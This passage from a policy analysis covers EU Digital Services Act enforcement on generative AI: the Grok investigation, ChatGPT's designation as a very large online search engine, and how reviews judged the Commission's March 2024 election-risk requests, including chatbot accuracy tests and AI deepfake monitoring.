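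On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation to X's recommender systems, including X's planned switch to one based on Grok. It is examining Grok both as a tool that generates content and as part of the system that selects which posts people see.

The Commission's November 2026 list shows no preliminary findings or interim measures in the Grok case, and Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December. The DSA sets no deadline for a decision. In the three DSA cases that the Commission lists as ending in fines, it took about 19 months from opening the case to fine the online marketplace Temu, almost 24 months for X and 28 months for AliExpress. At that pace, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028.

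The EU has meanwhile banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in the week Vergnolle was writing. She doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The Grok case supports her view to some extent, since X already had a duty to assess such features before launch.

### ChatGPT enters the strict tier

ChatGPT was outside the Digital Services Act's strict tier in March 2024, so the requests covered generative AI only within search engines and social platforms. Microsoft's Copilot ran on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but if both chatbots had given a voter the same wrong polling date, only Microsoft would have had to account for the risk.

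On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including those on elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that no other generative AI service had been designated in its own right.

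The decision depends on the DSA's definition of a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users search, in principle, all websites and may return results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can answer prompts "including by searching the web". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say they argued for this classification in 2023, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT web access.

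The words "in any format" make it fairly easy to treat a written answer as a search result. It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an intermediary, because that term normally describes a service that carries or stores other people's information, and ChatGPT writes its own answers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that ChatGPT counts as a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. This seems weak, since storing feedback is incidental to answering a question. The article's better argument draws on the Commission's decision to fine X, in which the Commission put substance over formal classification when it defined a "provider". As of February 2026, when the article appeared, no court had interpreted the definition for generative AI. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in the EU courts, and OpenAI could do the same.

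How a chatbot is classified can also affect who is liable for what it writes. *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, an article by The Next Web, argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform could have given OpenAI the legal protection that companies get when they host other people's content.

It is still unsettled whether the new duties cover chats in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. The Next Web interprets the designation as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure. The 159.1 million people who use search are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, but the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in the designation. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related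 system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, much as Vergnolle argues for Grok.

Whether the duties extend beyond web search matters for the hallucinations that worried the Commission in 2024. A chatbot that answers from its training alone has no current web page to check and no retrieved source to show the user, so an error may be harder to notice. Duties limited to web search would not cover some of the answers most exposed to that risk.

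OpenAI will have to take a position in its first risk assessment, which the Commission will see well before the public does. X published its first assessment more than 14 months after sending it to the Commission. With a similar delay, OpenAI's would not be public until about spring 2028. Researchers may learn something sooner, because the designation also gives them a right to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks.

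## How do later reviews judge the exercise?

No later review appears to judge the March 2024 requests on their own. Official reviewers treated them as one of many preparations for the election. Independent researchers mostly studied what happened during the campaign and did not try to link it to the requests. One sentence in a Commission memo comes closest to judging information requests as a tool.

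### What the official reviewers credited

The European Board for Digital Services, in which national DSA regulators work with the Commission, published its post-election report on 29 July 2024. Its main conclusion, quoted by Calvet-Bademunt (2024) in *Digital Services Act Roundup*, was that the preparations "were successful" because no major or systemic disinformation incident had disrupted the vote. The Board also wrote that the preparations and coordinated response had "paid off", according to Kroet (2024) in *Disinformation code needs formal place under DSA, regulators say*.

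The Board counted the platforms' response to generative AI risks among the good signs, Stieffatre reported in *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation, according to EDPB report*. (The headline mistakenly names the EU's data protection board.) Stieffatre added that some platforms, including Meta, had improved their moderation and reporting policies, but that these changes could not be directly linked to the Commission's election guidelines. Linking them to the March information requests is even harder, because nobody outside the Commission and the platforms has read the letters.

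The Commission was partly assessing its own work in the Board's report. The report covered the Commission's guidelines, enforcement and meetings with platforms, and the Commission helped to prepare it, according to the European Commission's announcement of the report (2024).

The Board also covered the stress test of April 2024, a tabletop exercise in which platforms, national regulators and civil society groups worked through invented crises. The European Commission's *Commission stress tests platforms’ election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024) lists scenarios that included deepfakes, coordinated fake accounts, online harassment and deliberate lies about how to vote. None of the listed scenarios involved a chatbot that misinformed voters by mistake, although hallucination was one of the three election risks in the March letters. The participants found gaps in the platforms'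 preparations and in their cooperation with others. The Commission did not publish a list of these gaps, so outsiders can't check whether the platforms closed them in the six weeks before the vote.

The European Commission published its own full review, the *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025), a year after the election. The report's AI section has one sentence on the March requests, which records that the Commission sent them. The longer staff working document published with it repeats that sentence in its own AI section, without adding what the companies answered or whether they changed anything.

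In its conclusions, the Commission credited the guidelines, the tabletop exercises, the Code's rapid response system, discussions among national election authorities and an EU arrangement for sharing information in a crisis. It did not name the information requests, which suggests that it did not see them as a main reason for the quiet election. The omission is probably not a criticism, since the list was illustrative and the Commission also wrote that DSA tools in general had "shown their added value".

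The member states had asked for more than this when the Council, in May 2024, invited the Commission to report on how effective the available tools had been and where they fell short. The report's introduction lists surveys of governments and parties, comments from citizens, and reports by election observers and civil society as sources, but not the platforms' replies to the Commission's letters.

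The European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024), a working paper prepared under the Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová, contains the only sentence that judges information requests. It says that such requests "send a strong signal, sometimes resulting in direct corrective action". By October 2024 the Commission had sent the largest services more than fifty requests on subjects including election risks and disinformation.

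The memo gives no example, but a request on another subject is a plausible one. The Commission asked LinkedIn whether advertisers could use membership of LinkedIn groups to target people by sensitive traits such as political opinion or ethnic origin. Calvet-Bademunt reported that LinkedIn then switched off that form of targeting in the EU. The request concerned a specific feature that LinkedIn could remove, and advertisers could see that it was gone. The March questions were much broader, and a company could have answered them by rewriting an internal risk assessment that no outsider would see.

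### What monitors found during the campaign

Much of the official evidence on disinformation came from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers. Each month, EDMO asked its fact-checking members, more than 50 organisations, how many of their articles dealt with a given topic, according to its *Task Force on the 2024 European Parliament Elections*. The share of articles about the EU rose from 5% in January 2024 to 15% in May, the highest since the count began a year earlier.

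According to EDMO figures cited by the European Commission, AI-generated content made up around 4% of fact-checked disinformation in the weeks before the vote, compared with 5% in the preceding months. This is reasonable evidence that fact-checkers did not face a surge of AI fakes, but weaker evidence about how much AI content voters saw. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, an article about a post with fifty views counts as much as one about a post with five million, and a fake that nobody recognises as AI-made isn't counted as AI. The share can also stay level while the number of AI-generated items grows.

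EDMO's members had particularly feared a fake audio recording in the last days of the campaign, like one that circulated before Slovakia's September 2023 election, because audio is hard to verify quickly. EDMO recruited volunteer AI experts who could give a joint opinion on suspicious material between 3 and 10 June, but nobody needed to call on them.

Political parties were a more ordinary source of AI content. Three research groups, DFRLab, Alliance4Europe and AI Forensics, collected 131 AI-generated items that parties had posted without a label. France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega used such content most, according to the European Commission memo. Lega also used its images in advertisements that reached an estimated 3 million users of Meta's services. Many of the parties' images showed EU flags and institutions, so not all of them would count as deepfakes.

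The count of 131 items is a minimum, and some appeared on Telegram and VKontakte, which had not received the March requests. The items are still relevant because the platforms' labelling depended largely on uploaders being honest. All the European political parties had signed a code of conduct that asked for clear labels on such material, but established national parties posted it unlabelled.

The Commission concluded that, with limited exceptions, highly manipulative deepfakes "were not prominent" and that people mostly used cruder fakes or real images with false captions. According to the European Commission staff document, however, election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found disinformation across member states, including deepfake videos that discredited politicians. Both findings can be right if deepfakes appeared in many countries but few spread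 widely.

The Kofi Annan Foundation published *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* in 2024 with Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group that monitors online debate around elections. The paper deals only with generative AI, covering incidents in the campaign, the techniques and motives behind them, the policy response and how the public perceived AI's effect on online information.

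The least flattering numbers for the platforms come from a European network of fact-checkers. It followed 1,321 posts in 26 member states that its members had rated as disinformation between February and June 2024, and looked for any visible response, such as a label or a removal. There was none for 45% of the posts. The European Commission memo gives the results by company:

| Service | Share of posts with a visible response |
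|---|---|
| Meta's services | About 80% |
| TikTok | 40% |
| X | 30% |
| YouTube | 25% |

The study covered all kinds of disinformation, so it doesn't show how the platforms handled AI content. It would also have missed measures that outsiders can't see, such as showing a post to fewer people. But all the companies in the table had received the March requests, and three of them took no visible action on most of the posts. This casts doubt on the Board's confidence that the preparations had worked.

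### Chatbots, the risk that incident reports miss

Official reviewers were looking for disinformation incidents, and a chatbot's wrong answer to one voter in a private conversation doesn't look like one. Fact-checkers never see the exchange, and no one sends the platform an urgent notice about it. The reviewers' finding of no major incident is therefore weak evidence about hallucination, and researchers had to look for these errors by questioning the chatbots directly.

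Correctiv, a German investigative newsroom, asked Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT political questions before the vote. None correctly named the leading German candidates. They also invented information, recommended Telegram channels that did not exist and sometimes suggested far-right sources, according to the European Commission staff document. Democracy Reporting International tested the same three chatbots and also found that they failed to answer election questions accurately.

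AI Forensics and Democracy Reporting International later examined the companies' safeguards. According to the European Commission memo, they found some progress, but also inconsistencies between models and languages. The blocks on election questions worked far better in Gemini than in Copilot, but they don't show that the models had become more accurate. All these results are for 2024 chatbots and don't show how accurate current ones are.

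The Commission's requests may have encouraged these changes at Google and Microsoft. But OpenAI also reported limiting the prompts its tools would accept, and the Commission had sent it no request because ChatGPT was not yet in the DSA's strict tier. Public criticism, the companies' voluntary pledge in Munich or fear of embarrassment may have been enough to prompt the changes.

The staff document also says that people may stop checking original sources when search engines give AI-written answers. It cites a study of Microsoft's Bing chatbot by AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit that examines algorithms. The study came out in December 2023, three months before the Commission wrote to Microsoft.

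AlgorithmWatch proposed that, under the election guidelines, chatbots answer any question about elections with a ranked list of links, as a traditional search engine does. The Commission chose a milder version and recommended that chatbots show their sources where possible. Users keep the convenience of a written answer, but the answer may still misstate its source.

### Why a quiet election proves little

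The official claim that preparedness helped prevent major incidents became stronger with each document. Just after the vote, EDMO's fact-checking coordinator Tommaso Canetta wrote that awareness and readiness "could have deterred malicious actors" from a major late attempt. In July, the Board used almost the same words, as quoted in Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024), and then wrote that the lack of incidents was "probably" due to the high level of preparedness. In its June 2025 report, the European Commission wrote that the absence of major incidents "demonstrates the EU's preparedness". It cited no new evidence of deterrence to justify the stronger wording.

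Even if preparation helped, isolating the effect of the requests is practically impossible. The letters, the guidelines and the stress test came within six weeks of one another, and there is no similar group of large services that did not receive the letters. The platforms were also working under the voluntary Code, and national authorities were making their own preparations.

A simpler explanation, and the one with the most evidence, is that convincing deepfakes saw limited use, so there was less to stop than people had feared. Meta reported that AI had given Russian influence operations "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". OpenAI saw no meaningful increase in their audience, and Microsoft judged AI's effect on the election to be low. These companies have an interest in playing down the harm done with their products, but their accounts fit EDMO's low AI share and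 the Commission's finding that most fakes were crude. Old methods were also cheap and available. The Russian operation Doppelganger imitated seven real media outlets and used thousands of fake accounts to send readers to its articles.

Monitors may also have missed some deepfakes. Democracy Reporting International lists access to publicly available data as the first challenge in the early implementation of the DSA. At a Commission meeting with platforms and authorities, participants concluded that there had been no widespread distribution of AI deepfakes "measured so far". That qualifier is appropriate because monitors with poor data could easily have missed many deepfakes that reached small audiences, especially in languages with few fact-checkers, although they are unlikely to have missed one that millions of people saw.

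The TikTok case over Romania's election is a further reason not to treat one quiet vote as evidence of lasting readiness, since it came only months later and under the same law and guidelines. Less than two weeks before the Board declared success, *Navigating platform power* (2024), an article by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, had argued that the difficulties of implementing the DSA were only beginning to emerge.

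### The argument over secrecy

The Commission may hold evidence that would settle part of this, such as dated risk assessments showing whether a company changed a product after 14 March. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, argues that outsiders cannot properly scrutinise DSA enforcement while such material stays secret. The paper is a case study of an earlier request, which the Commission sent to X on 12 October 2023, and of the formal proceedings that followed on 18 December. It doesn't discuss the generative AI requests.

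The text of the request is secret, so the paper compares the press release about it with the Commission's published decision to open the case. Both cover several of the same subjects, including notices about illegal content and measures against systemic risks, and the decision refers to X's reply. The paper concludes that the case followed from the request. But X's reply is also secret, so readers can't tell which part of it made the Commission suspicious, or how much of the suspicion came from other sources.

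The paper warns that this could let companies appear to comply without changing much, and that the firms they pay to audit them could shape the standard of compliance. It also warns that users and researchers, whom the law is meant to serve, are shut out of what becomes a negotiation between the regulator and the company. The Commission has also been inconsistent, publishing some of its decisions to open cases in full and announcing others only in press releases, without explaining why.

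The criticism of secrecy is convincing, but the link between the request and the case is weaker than the paper suggests. The press release covered so many subjects that some overlap was almost inevitable. Three of the five suspicions in the decision, about the blue checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, do not appear in the press release as the paper describes it. The Commission eventually fined X for those three.

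Outsiders could test much of that by using the site, but judging a risk assessment depends heavily on internal documents. This may be why reaching a finding on questions about systemic risk, like those of March 2024, takes so long. X is only one case, but the provisional findings against Meta over scam advertisements, which do concern systemic risk, also took a long time.

Confidentiality made the most sense before the vote. The deadline was short, and companies that expected publication would probably have spent much of that time deciding what to black out. They might also have been less frank. A public list of the deepfakes that a platform failed to detect would have helped anyone planning to make a deepfake. A company that has only received questions can also fairly object to being publicly treated as a suspect.

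These reasons are much weaker now that the election is long past, and they always justified withholding the replies more than withholding the questions. The Commission could publish the questions, with confidential details removed, and a summary of the measures the eight services had in place. Researchers could then compare the companies' private assurances with what AI Forensics and others found at the time.

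Article 35(2) of the DSA provides one route for making general lessons public. It requires the Board, together with the Commission, to report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on good practice in reducing them. In June 2024 the Commission invited bids for a study to inform the first report, with an estimated value of €600,000 for up to four months' work. The reports cover many services and are a suitable place to record how providers handle generative AI, but the Board is not legally required to assess whether a particular set of information requests made any difference.
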